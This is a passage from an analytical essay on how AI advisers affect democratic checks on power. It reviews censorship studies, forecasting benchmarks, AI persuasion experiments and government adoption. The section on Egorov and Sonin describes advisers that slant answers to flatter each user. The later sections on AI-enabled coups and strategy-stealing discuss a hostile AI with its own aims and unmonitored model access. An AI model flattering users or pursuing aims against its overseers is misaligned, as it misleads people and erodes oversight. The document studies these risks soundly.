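Chen and Yang think fear was not the main explanation, since $2.50 would hardly persuade someone who expected trouble with the police. Fewer than 1% of the students said they were unaware of censorship, so ignorance of it doesn't explain their behavior either. They seem to have underestimated how much foreign news would add to what they already read, and changed their minds after trying it. Habit could also explain some of the lasting change, and the experiment wasn't designed to separate its effect from that of students changing their minds.

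"We need to tell people where to look," Yang told the American Economic Association when the study came out. His experiment suggests that telling them isn't enough. The newsletters told students where to look, but it took a small payment to get them to do it. The newsletters may still have helped, because every encouraged student got them first and nobody got the quizzes alone.

A government or charity that hands out free AI advisers could easily repeat the first half of this experiment. People might use them every day for homework and travel plans but never ask why parliament is changing the rules for the election commission. Subscription numbers, and even hours of use, would make such a programme look successful. A better measure would be how many people asked about something a politician preferred them to ignore.

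Low demand should be less of a problem among people who hold power to account than among the public. The quizzes gave students a reason to look for information, which reporters and auditors already have because of their jobs. This is another reason, along with the evidence from the Brazilian audits, to start with the people who uncover information. But even professionals may underestimate a tool they haven't tried, so a newsroom that buys an AI adviser might also need to give its reporters a paid week to test it on stories they know well.

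### How governments adapted

Governments also learned from the spread of these tools. King, Pan and Roberts studied China's response in *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China* (2014) by writing posts on Chinese social media sites and tracking which ones the censors removed. Criticism of the government and its leaders often stayed up, but posts about events that could bring people into the streets tended to disappear. Their 2017 study of posts fabricated by the government found that these mostly changed the subject rather than argued with critics.

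This selective approach partly solves the autocrat's information problem. When citizens complain about a corrupt mayor, the ruler may learn something he wants to know, and he can punish the mayor. Posts announcing a march are much more dangerous to him because citizens learn about each other from them. Chen and Yang cite other research arguing that China's government allows some sensitive posts so that it can respond to discontent, and that officials can use social media to detect and predict protests. So a prepared government can also use the tool that helped Russians organise in 2011 to predict where the next protest will be.

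Censors can also rely on inconvenience, because most people don't look very hard for blocked information. China's government has allowed many tools for getting around its censorship, probably because businesses need them, but it cuts off some of the cheaper ones during the annual meeting of the People's Congress. A determined dissident will find another way to connect, but a student with a mild interest in politics may not bother.

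Heavy-handed censorship can backfire. When China suddenly blocked Instagram in 2014, many users got tools to bypass the block and then visited other blocked sites for the first time. In 2016, some students in Beijing noticed that the government had blocked *The Economist* over its coverage of China's leaders, and they spent more time reading it as a result. A ruler who wanted to keep citizens from using a popular AI adviser might therefore do better to make it slow, or vague about politics, than to ban it.

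Governments have also acquired AI of their own. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) combines data on unrest in China since the early 2010s with records of local governments' purchases from facial-recognition AI companies. Local authorities bought more of the technology after unrest. People are more likely to protest in good weather, so the study used weather to test whether the technology reduced unrest. Good weather led to less unrest in places that had bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less. The companies that won the contracts also developed more new products for both commercial and government customers, so spending on repression seems to have helped fund the next generation of AI.

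Unlike censorship, which restricts what people can learn, facial recognition makes it more dangerous to act on what they know, because protesters can no longer count on being anonymous in a crowd. In the previous section's game of resistance, weaker regimes can survive when resisting is more dangerous, and giving citizens more accurate private advice wouldn't undo this.

The study covers a state with a large police force and courts that don't restrain it. An elected leader who bought the same cameras might face judges who limited their use. The cameras would be more useful to him once he had captured the courts, which is another way that losing an early check makes later ones harder to defend.

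### Which findings carry over to advisers

The way governments adapted seems the most likely to carry over to AI advisers, because it doesn't depend on whether a tool informs or advises. A government could let people ask AI advisers about potholes and corrupt mayors but block help with planning a march. It could build this restriction into the model as well as the network, a danger that a later section covers.

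Demand for political information will probably be low among users of AI advisers too. But while a student had to decide to open the *New York Times*, somebody using an adviser to fill in a tax form could learn in passing that a disputed decree had changed the rules. An adviser that kept bringing up politics unasked, however, would annoy people, and the governing party would call it propaganda.

VK seems to have helped Russians coordinate protests, and its users could see their friends announcing that they would join. Conversations with an AI adviser are normally private, so there is little reason to expect advisers to have the same effect without added features that connect users to each other. The Russian protests are therefore not good evidence that giving everyone a private adviser would lead people to protest.

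Advisers should be able to change opinions at least as effectively as the mobile internet did, since they can both deliver a leaked document and explain it. It is harder to predict what people would do with their new opinions. The Beijing students had new information but nobody to suggest how they could use it in China. An adviser could point out lawful ways to object and estimate the risks of each. It might also look at a student's prospects and honestly advise her to apply to graduate school abroad.

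The gains for Europe's populists may depend more on which information tool voters use. Somebody who reads about a minister's offshore company learns nothing about the plans of the party that will replace him. An AI adviser could examine both the minister's conduct and the challenger's programme, and tell a disillusioned voter that the programme would put the courts under party control. But the voter would have to ask, and Graham and Svolik's experiment suggests that many voters would choose the challenger anyway if they liked his other policies.

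Phones and social media gave rulers a lot of new data, but their officials still had to read it, decide what it meant and recommend a response. AI advisers can do much of that work. The studies of Russia, Africa and 3G end between 2011 and 2017, before governments had such help. These studies may therefore overstate how much the public would gain from a new tool when the government also has a good AI adviser.

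## How well today's AI advisers improve judgment, and who uses them

Forecasting is a good first test of AI advisers because a president who wants to postpone an election and a newspaper that suspects him both need to know what is likely to happen next. Researchers can also score forecasting more objectively than any other part of political judgment, because events eventually show who was right.

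### Machines against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench is a public benchmark that compares AI systems' predictions of real events with those of superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Some questions come from data series such as economic statistics, where an AI benefits from being able to look up a lot of past data. Others come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on these questions, the first AI to do so.

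The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for this comparison in 2024. It now extrapolates from them, which it admits becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells human forecasts.

The market questions have another weakness, because ForecastBench supplies the current market price along with the question. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that a program that simply copied this price would have outscored 442 of the 527 forecasters the benchmark had tested by 11 August 2026. None of the 527, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, had reliably beaten the price. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) is more encouraging. Its system also fell short of the market consensus, but a combination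 of the two beat the consensus alone, so the system must have picked up something that the traders had missed.

Market prices are already public, so if people are betting on whether a president will postpone an election, a reporter can look up the odds for free. An adviser would be more valuable on questions no market covers, such as whether a speaker will use an obscure clause to fill seats on an election commission, but the benchmark is less informative about those questions.

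Live tournaments avoid the problem of the old baseline. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has repeatedly matched a team of professional forecasters against a team of the best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer, a margin that could easily be due to chance. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times). In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the experienced forecaster de Neufville (2026) abandons his view of a year earlier that language models can't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the tournament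 results support his new view.

The average bot is much worse. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question, so giving everyone an average bot would fall well short of broad access.

### Where feedback is slow

Some sceptics expect AI to improve fastest in fields with quick, easy feedback, like mathematics and programming, and slowly in strategy and politics. Developers can check right away whether a program runs, so they can train a model on millions of attempts, but it may take decades to find out whether a constitutional compromise was wise. If the sceptics are right, AI could greatly improve surveillance software long before it improves anyone's political judgment.

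The forecasting results count against a simple version of this argument, because the best bots went from clearly behind to roughly level in about a year. But developers achieved this partly by speeding up the feedback. The Hindustan Times describes how a start-up can give its bot a snapshot of past data, see how different instructions would have changed its prediction of an event, and run it again. Human forecasters can't repeat a prediction this way because they can't forget the outcome. Testing on past events can also mislead. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on several claims of superforecaster-level accuracy because they rest on questions that had already resolved, where information about the outcome can leak into the test. Live tournaments avoid this problem because the outcomes aren't yet known.

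Choices between strategies are harder to evaluate. If an opposition party sues instead of bargaining, nobody finds out what bargaining would have achieved. Economists come closest to a test when they measure the effects of an intervention. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) compared AI predictions with 3,068 measured effects from 39 papers. More capable models seemed to do better, though fewer of the papers were recent enough to test the newest models fairly. This is progress in predicting what an action will do, but a fight over a supreme court happens once, under conditions that economists cannot repeat.

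The sceptics' argument applies to only some of a ruler's problems. In 1982 General Galtieri needed to know whether Britain would fight for the Falklands, and the best current AI systems can answer that kind of question about as well as the best human forecasters. But their scores on such questions are a poor guide to how well they would have advised him on saving his regime.

### People with an AI beside them

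An adviser's value depends on how accurate its users become. *AI-Augmented Predictions*, a preregistered trial from 2024, gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant to consult. One group had an assistant designed to give high-quality advice. Another had one designed to be overconfident and to often ignore how frequently similar events happen. A control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions.

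*AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) found that both assistants made people's predictions 24% to 28% more accurate than those of the control group. With one unusual question excluded, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%. Bad advice helped surprisingly much, perhaps because people ignored the assistant's numbers and used its facts, or because they benefited from having to explain themselves. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the trial can't show which explanation is right.

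A smaller and more recent pilot suggests that an average improvement can hide large differences. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) had people forecast live questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money. Some worked without AI, and others used one of four models, ranging from a small Llama model to Gemini 3 Pro. The score is the average squared gap between the probability given and what happened, multiplied by 100. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 25.

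| Forecaster | Number of people | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | | 3.5 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | | 5.5 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 13.5, only slightly better than the people without it and far worse than the AI on its own. The nine who used it to check a guess would have done better by answering 50% to every question. A ruler who has made up his mind may well use an adviser this way, and so may a partisan voter.

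Ming sorted people into these groups after watching how they worked, and two of the groups had only nine members, so the pilot can't show that the way people used the AI caused their scores. The people who supposedly copied the AI also did much worse than the AI did, which is strange. Still, the pilot is a useful warning that a judge or reporter with an excellent adviser won't automatically make good judgments.

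Ming also gave 30 other people a model that asked them questions and refused to give answers. Nine of them reasoned with it in the productive way, a slightly higher share than in the main group, but users rated their satisfaction only 1 or 2 out of 10. People might stop using an adviser that made them think harder.

If many people rely on AI advisers, they may all make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that AI systems make correlated forecasting errors. It found no sign that these errors had spread to human forecasters on Metaculus, but those forecasters are experienced and care about calibration, so a busy newsroom might be easier to mislead. The study also did not randomly assign anyone to use AI.

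### Chatbots compared with web search

Voters mostly need to know what is true now, and the best evidence on whether AI helps them learn it comes largely from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 1,147 people in Britain researched two of four issues: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and others used a search engine. Before and after, everyone used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with true and false statements.

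Researching with a chatbot or a search engine widened the gap between people's belief in true statements and their belief in false ones by about a quarter of a point. The estimated difference between the two tools was only 0.02 points, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues treat this as no difference in practice, but the interval extends well beyond the 0.05 points they had set as the limit of a negligible effect, in both directions. The trial therefore gives no sign that chatbots inform people better or worse than search engines, but it doesn't rule out a modest difference.

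This result should reassure anyone who feared that chatbots would misinform voters, but it gives less support to the hope that AI advisers will strengthen elections, because voters without them would still have search engines. The chatbot's clearest benefit in this trial was speed, with people finishing their research in about 18 minutes instead of 20. The UK AI Security Institute notes in *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* that the study covered short sessions in one country with a handful of models, and that newer models may behave differently.

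The participants also had a task, and the students in Beijing showed how rarely people look for political information without one. Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 eligible voters just after Britain's 2024 election. About 13% had used a chatbot to research current affairs or political issues in the run-up to the vote. When asked more directly where they had got their political information, 9% named chatbots and 54% named television.

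*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined what people ask AI for when politics comes up. Information seeking, writing and work on documents made up 89.5% of requests, and subjects included taxes, courts and state services. Most people therefore seem to want practical help, though some might learn about a disputed decree while getting it.

Tools built for elections may attract more interest. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), users of a chatbot that helps people compare parties generally said they understood the political landscape better afterwards. But they were rating their own learning, and daily chatbot users were more than twice as likely to report a larger gain as people who rarely or never used one, so some of the reported gain may reflect enthusiasm for chatbots.

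### Slanted advice that helps

*Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* reports randomised trials in which 2,500 people judged pieces of information with help from versions of GPT-4o, some of which had a political slant. People with a slanted assistant performed better, engaged more and showed less bias in their judgments than people with a neutral one. They gained most when the assistant's slant opposed their own views. These results challenge the assumption that a good political adviser should be neutral.

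Partisan assistants probably helped more than neutral ones because people argue with an assistant they can see is partisan, but accept a neutral one without thinking. Yet people trusted the partisan assistants too little and gave the neutral ones too much credit. This mismatch between perceived and actual help disappeared when people had two assistants, with biases on either side of their own position.

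Given this finding, a court or newsroom could take the inexpensive precaution of asking one system for the best case for a decree and another for the best case against it. The finding is harder to apply to the public because the researchers chose and balanced the slants in their trials, while users choosing a single partisan assistant would probably pick one that agrees with them.

Slants also arise without anyone choosing them. Stanford FSI, a research institute at Stanford University, describes an experiment from the final week of Japan's general election of February 2026. Researchers asked five AI models from three companies which party various invented voters should support. The models overwhelmingly sent voters with left-leaning views to the Japanese Communist Party. The researchers trace this to the information that the models could reach online. A reader who thinks the company has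 trained its model to be neutral could still get a slanted recommendation from whatever the model happened to find. (Owners and governments can also impose a slant deliberately, which is a separate danger.)

Politicians can exploit distrust of AI advisers even when the advice is sound. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a preregistered American experiment in which 2,144 people talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Some first read a short message claiming that the model was biased against their party, and the conversation then did less to change their minds. A leader who wants his supporters to ignore what an AI adviser tells them about a power grab may therefore only need to claim that it favors the opposition, rather than block it.

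### Why an adviser tells people what they would like to hear

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models how advice can become slanted towards each user separately. In the model, the adviser knows more than the user about some fact that matters to her, and it aims both to be accurate and to leave her feeling well off. This is realistic even if the adviser has no feelings. Summerfield and colleagues explain that developers train AI models partly on people's ratings of answers, and that people tend to reward answers that echo their own views.

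A stripped-down version with invented numbers shows the main steps. Let *θ* be how dangerous the clause on page 60 really is, from 0 to 100. Let *w* be the answer the user would like to hear, and *m* the answer the adviser gives. A weight λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much pleasing her counts. The adviser chooses *m* to minimise

(1 − λ)(*m* − *θ*)² + λ(*m* − *w*)²

The first term is the cost of being wrong and the second is the cost of disappointing her. The best compromise is

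*m* = (1 − λ)*θ* + λ*w*

Suppose λ is 0.5. A supporter of the governing party hopes to hear 20, and an opponent hopes to hear 100.

| True danger | Answer to the supporter | Answer to the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 | 90 |
| 40 | 30 | 70 |

If both users take these answers at face value, they end up 40 points apart on a question of fact, even though they asked the same adviser about the same clause. Egorov and Sonin find that such trust polarises users, because they mistake answers tailored to their politics for information.

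If the supporter knows exactly what the adviser is doing, she can remove the slant by doubling its answer and subtracting 20, which turns 50 back into 80 and 30 back into 40. But the table also shows that the adviser halves the difference between a serious threat and a moderate one. When the true danger falls by 40 points, its answer falls by only 20.

A user who knows about the slant and corrects for it can still learn less, because words are vague and she may misread the adviser's answers. If she could read them perfectly, the slant would do no harm. But suppose she misjudges an answer like "fairly worrying" by 10 points. With an honest adviser, her estimate would be off by 10. With this one, she has to double the answer, which also doubles her mistake, so she could be off by 20. If λ were 0.8, she would have to multiply by five and could be off by 50.

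The simple version leaves out how the adviser responds to users who recognize its flattery. In Egorov and Sonin's model, greater sophistication can help people interpret the adviser's messages but also make those messages worse. A plausible reason is that the adviser has to flatter more to please someone who discounts flattery.

Two of their other results bear on checks on power. Better-informed people get more informative and less slanted advice, which favours a judge who knows election law over a voter who doesn't. The slant does the most damage when what people want to believe differs from what they already think. The model therefore gives more reason to worry about a legislator from the governing party who suspects that the clause is dangerous and hopes it isn't than about people whose wishes and beliefs agree, who are the subject of most warnings about echo chambers. The legislator is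 one of the few people whose vote could stop the clause, and an adviser that slants its advice toward what he hopes may talk him out of his doubts.

An auditor could also use the model to test advisers. In the simple version, the auditor asks the same question twice, posing first as the supporter and then as the opponent. The answers differ by 40 points and the two users' hopes by 80, so λ must be 0.5, whatever the true danger is. Egorov and Sonin show that varying people's stated preferences and prior beliefs separately can reveal how far an AI's answers respond to the facts, even when nobody can change the facts. A newspaper could run such a test on a public chatbot.

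Experiments have produced mixed evidence on how much flattery matters. In a second study with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction changed what people came to believe about true and false statements. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (August 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates in order of preference. The experiment varied whether the AI's information favoured the system and how much the AI flattered the user. Slanted information strongly affected people's attitudes, and flattery had a smaller but significant effect.

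Few people have firm opinions about ranked-choice voting, so they may have been easier to persuade than people asked about immigration. A clause in a public administration bill is more like ranked-choice voting than immigration in this respect. The experiment also suggests that an adviser's choice of facts matters more than its tone, so a polite, unflattering adviser could still mislead people by leaving out inconvenient evidence.

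### Persuaders and listeners

Politicians can also use AI advisers to write arguments that persuade other people. In 2024 Summerfield and colleagues judged that AI could cheaply produce messages about as persuasive as those written by people. Newer systems are more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had people in Britain rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rate it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

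The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had paid time to research them and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than they did. Many of the debaters then spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

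The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across all conditions, the total number of claims predicted a conversation's persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did.

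In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A text conversation with a professional canvasser beforehand raised donations by about 7 pence, while one with the AI raised them by about 21 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A president who sets the date of a referendum can therefore schedule these conversations for the final week, if he can get voters to have them. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people outside a paid study may not chat with a persuader for 14 minutes, and that reaching many people can matter more than persuading each one.

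Neither suspicion nor knowledge protected listeners much. Whether they thought a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (correlation 0.05). Knowing more about the issue reduced the AI's lead over human persuaders only from about 7 points to about 5.

None of the listeners had an AI adviser of their own, so the experiments don't show whether AI helps persuaders more than it protects their targets. In principle, an adviser could protect listeners by checking claims for them. Someone who spent half a minute checking each of 37 claims would need more than 18 minutes, longer than the conversation lasted, while an AI could check them all in a fraction of that time. AI can also correct false beliefs. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which three rounds of conversation with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by up to 20%,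 with effects that could last two months.

But the persuader can start the conversation, while the listener has to suspect that something is wrong and ask. A persuader could also call the listener's adviser biased, a tactic that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested. For now, AI probably helps persuaders more than listeners, although its effects fade, so the gap is smaller than the headline results suggest.

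Cheap AI persuasion doesn't automatically favour incumbents. Hackenburg and colleagues note that it could help grassroots campaigners compete with richer rivals. The students who campaigned against Hugo Chávez's first attempt to abolish presidential term limits might have found it useful, but Chávez might have too, and he could have used it in far more conversations.

### Who has advisers at work

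We know more about how executive branches use AI than about how anyone else does. For *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, AlgorithmWatch, which studies how automated systems affect society, looked at officials in Germany, Switzerland and Britain, partly because transparency laws and official publications make governments easier to examine than politicians and advisers outside government. An opposition party that hasn't disclosed its use of AI may be using it heavily or hardly at all.

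Governments have bought AI services on a large scale. In August 2025 the US agency that handles federal purchasing agreed a deal under which OpenAI offered ChatGPT to executive agencies for a year at $1 per agency. Days later Anthropic offered Claude to executive agencies, Congress and the courts at the same price. In December the Pentagon opened a chatbot service to about three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors.

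Large purchases of AI tools don't prove that officials make better decisions. In a British trial of Microsoft's Copilot, 20,000 civil servants estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, but the Department for Business and Trade's evaluation found no clear gain in productivity. Both concerned office work such as drafting and summarising. Top leaders' use of AI is closer to seeking advice. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked AI tools for a second opinion, and Swedish critics objected that voters had not elected ChatGPT.

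Legislatures have moved more cautiously. The US House of Representatives banned its staff from using Copilot in March 2024 over data security concerns, then announced in September 2025 that it would provide the tool to up to 6,000 of them. During those 18 months, congressional aides could not use Copilot to help them with long bills, though many of the officials who had helped write those bills could use it.

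Some newsrooms have built what the clause on page 60 calls for. CalMatters, a non-profit news organisation in California, runs a database of state legislators' votes, speeches and donations, and uses AI to flag unusual patterns for reporters to investigate. In 2024, *New York Times* reporters used AI to transcribe and search hundreds of hours of recorded meetings of activists who disputed election results. In both cases AI helped reporters notice things, but they still had to establish what had happened.

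Civil society groups have used simpler systems for longer. In 2016, Brazilian volunteers started a project called Serenata de Amor. Because Brazil publishes the expense claims of members of Congress, the project's program, Rosie, could check the claims and publicly flag suspicious ones.

AI advice has failed embarrassingly in court. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Lawyers in many countries have since made the same mistake, and by late 2025 researcher Damien Charlotin's public database listed hundreds of court cases involving AI-invented material. Opposing lawyers and judges can catch such errors because anyone can look up whether a case exists.

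AI mistakes are worse when they come from a judge's own office. In October 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, told the Senate that people in their offices had used AI to draft orders that contained serious errors. Both had withdrawn the orders after lawyers pointed out the mistakes, and said the drafts had gone out without the usual checks.

These failures hurt courts and newspapers more than they hurt a president's office. Judges and reporters have power only as long as people believe what they write, and they have to publish it where opponents can search it for mistakes. If an AI adviser invents a precedent in a confidential memo to the president, an aide may catch it or the plan may fail, but the public will probably never hear about it. People who hold officials to account therefore have to spend more of the time AI saves them checking its work than the president's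 staff does.

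## What changes when one side or both sides have the best advisers

Today's best AI forecasters are about as good as the best human ones, so a president with a good staff gains little, at least in forecasting, from sole access to an AI forecaster. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers future AI that surpasses top human experts at political strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking. It argues that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had such AI, because other people could use theirs to keep the group in check, but that those checks might fail if only a few people had it.

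### The case against exclusive access

Part of the danger is the quantity of advice. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person and works around the clock does a month of human thinking in a day. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a leading company could run between a million and ten billion copies by 2030, if AI by then uses computing power as efficiently as the human brain. A leader with sole use of that many copies could have them search for useful alliances, loopholes in the constitution, and deniable ways to weaken a court.

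In one fictional scenario, a head of state puts all advanced AI development under a new agency, citing national security, and keeps the best systems for himself. His party wins landslides with carefully targeted messages. He prosecutes opponents selectively, launches a cyberattack that people blame on a foreign power, takes emergency powers and finally dissolves the legislature. He uses AI for propaganda, surveillance and hacking as well as advice, so we can't tell from the story how far advice alone would have got him.

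In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, Davidson says that a leader who denies his opponents similar AI could gain a big advantage in political manoeuvring, but that it is much less clear whether this would be enough for a coup. He expects such a leader to use his AI adviser mainly to get AI systems that obey him into the army and the civil service. Once the leader has robot soldiers that obey him, he has little need for excellent strategic advice.

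The report also says that nobody knows how far AI will surpass people at political strategy. Extra workers seem to add less there than in technology, where more engineers can test more designs, because additional strategists would still have to outwit the same supreme court. Davidson told AXRP that he expects AI to become good at strategic planning later than at coding and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically. He thinks persuasion has come sooner.

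Davidson and colleagues expect fewer people to have the best AI advisers over time, however large an advantage those advisers give. Rising costs may force out all but the largest developers. If AI takes over AI research, the first company to automate it may increase its lead over the others, and a government might merge the remaining companies for security reasons. Access could narrow inside each company too. A chief executive could demand an unrestricted and unmonitored version of the best model because it makes him more productive, and a president could demand one on national security grounds. Human researchers need the best models for their work today, but they would lose that reason for access once AI did the research.

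The report also lists signs that point away from concentration. The models with the highest training costs came from four groups between 2000 and 2020, and from more than twenty since then. The cost of training a leading model has been growing about 2.5 times a year, but the computing power needed to match a given level of performance has been falling each year to about a third of the previous year's level. Leading the field is therefore getting harder, even as it gets easier to match earlier models. Davidson and colleagues still think concentration is more likely, though the industry could end up more or less concentrated than they forecast.

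### Copying the other side's strategy

Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, asks why other people wouldn't use powerful AI to stop whoever is misusing it. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) sets out the conditions under which they could.

The name comes from a proof about certain two-player games in which both players have the same moves available and an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any move, then pretend to be the second player and follow that strategy. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

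Christiano applies the idea to a world in which a hostile AI with its own aims controls 1% of all resources and people control 99%. He credits Jessica Taylor with the argument that people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the hostile AI. If each group used its own AI to copy whatever the hostile AI did, each should gain as much influence as the hostile AI, and people would keep about 99% of the total. The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy the hostile AI could use, a group with similar resources has a comparable one that works about as well.

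The same argument applies if the hostile AI is replaced by a would-be autocrat. If both sides have equally good AI, each keeps roughly the share of influence that its resources gave it. This severely limits someone with 1% of the resources, but a president who already has a loyal party, the police and the state broadcaster would keep a large share. By the time people worry about a president, the balance of power that equal AI preserves may already be bad.

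The assumption can fail, and Christiano lists a number of ways. These are the ones that bear most directly on a power grab:

- **Alignment.** People may be unable to make AI pursue their aims as effectively as a hostile AI pursues its own. In politics, AI might similarly serve a simple aim, such as winning votes, better than a complicated one, such as keeping officials honest.
- **Fragility.** People need to stay alive and keep their judgment, and an opponent may not have the same needs. A president can jail a judge, but she can't jail him.
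- **Persuasion.** Some people are easier to talk out of their aims than others, and some aims are easier to argue for.
- **Bargaining.** Someone who doesn't mind a destructive conflict can extract concessions from someone who does, as a general can by threatening civil war.
- **Recklessness.** Someone willing to risk disaster can take chances that a careful rival would refuse. A ruler who expects prison if he loses office has little reason to be careful.

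Most of these favour the would-be autocrat, but reckless leaders also make the sort of mistakes that ended many of the dictatorships Treisman studied.

People also can't copy a strategy they don't understand. A president can act on a subtle plan just because his adviser recommends it. A court has to give reasons, and an opposition coalition has to persuade several parties, so their advisers must find plans that other people can understand. Even with identical AI, those defending checks on power may therefore have fewer plans to choose from.

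### A contest with invented numbers

A simple contest shows how much depends on who gains what. Let *I* be the incumbent's effective strength and *D* the combined strength of everyone resisting him. Strength here means resources, such as money, votes, legal powers and loyal officials, multiplied by how well each side uses them. The incumbent's chance of winning is

*p* = *I* / (*I* + *D*)

Suppose he starts with twice the resources of the others. All the numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

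| Effect of AI | Incumbent's strength | Others' strength | Incumbent's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has it | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| It triples the incumbent's strength only | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| It triples everyone's strength | 6 | 3 | 67% |
| It multiplies the incumbent's strength by 1.5 and the others' by 3 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Its quality grows with the square root of spending, and the incumbent spends twice as much | 2.83 | 1 | 74% |

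When AI triples everyone's strength, broad access is much better than one-sided access, but the incumbent is exactly as likely to win as he was before anyone had AI. In the first section's terms, advice then favours neither offence nor defence. It favours defence if the incumbent's chance of winning ends at 50% and offence if it ends at 74%, although even at 74% the defenders are better off than if only the incumbent had AI advice.

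Writing *g* for the factor by which AI multiplies each side's strength makes the pattern clearer. The incumbent's odds of winning are

(his resources / their resources) × (*g* for him / *g* for them)

Better AI changes the odds only if it helps one side more than the other. A small improvement that reaches only one side has more effect than a tenfold improvement for both, which has none. The dispute about whether advisers strengthen or weaken checks on power is therefore about which gains each side can realistically expect.

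The 50% case arises if the incumbent's only advantage is that his staff give advice worth 2, while the opposition's staff give advice worth 1, and an AI adviser worth 3 then replaces both. His advice improves by half and theirs triples, so his advantage disappears. But if he also has twice as many other resources, he starts at 4 to 1, an 80% chance, and ends at 2 to 1, a 67% chance. He loses the advantage of better staff but keeps the advantage of his other resources, such as the police.

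The same contest explains why Davidson and colleagues can be optimistic about shared access. They have in mind a small group facing the rest of society. If the group has one unit of strength and everyone else has nine, its chance of winning is 10%. Tripling only the group's strength raises that to 25%, and reaching 92% would take a hundredfold increase. If everyone else gets the same AI, the chance falls back to 10%. A president with a legislative majority isn't in the small group's position, so sharing would do less to stop him.

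Among other simplifications, the model assumes that the incumbent's opponents act together, which the earlier game of resistance gave reasons to doubt. It also assumes that AI can multiply strength without limit, but a party with 40% of the seats can't turn itself into a majority by planning better.

### Who gains most from AI help

Many of economists' findings on who gains from AI at work look like the 50% case. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour. The less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the best agents became slightly faster but slightly worse. The assistant had learned from earlier conversations, so it probably passed on good agents' habits to the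 others.

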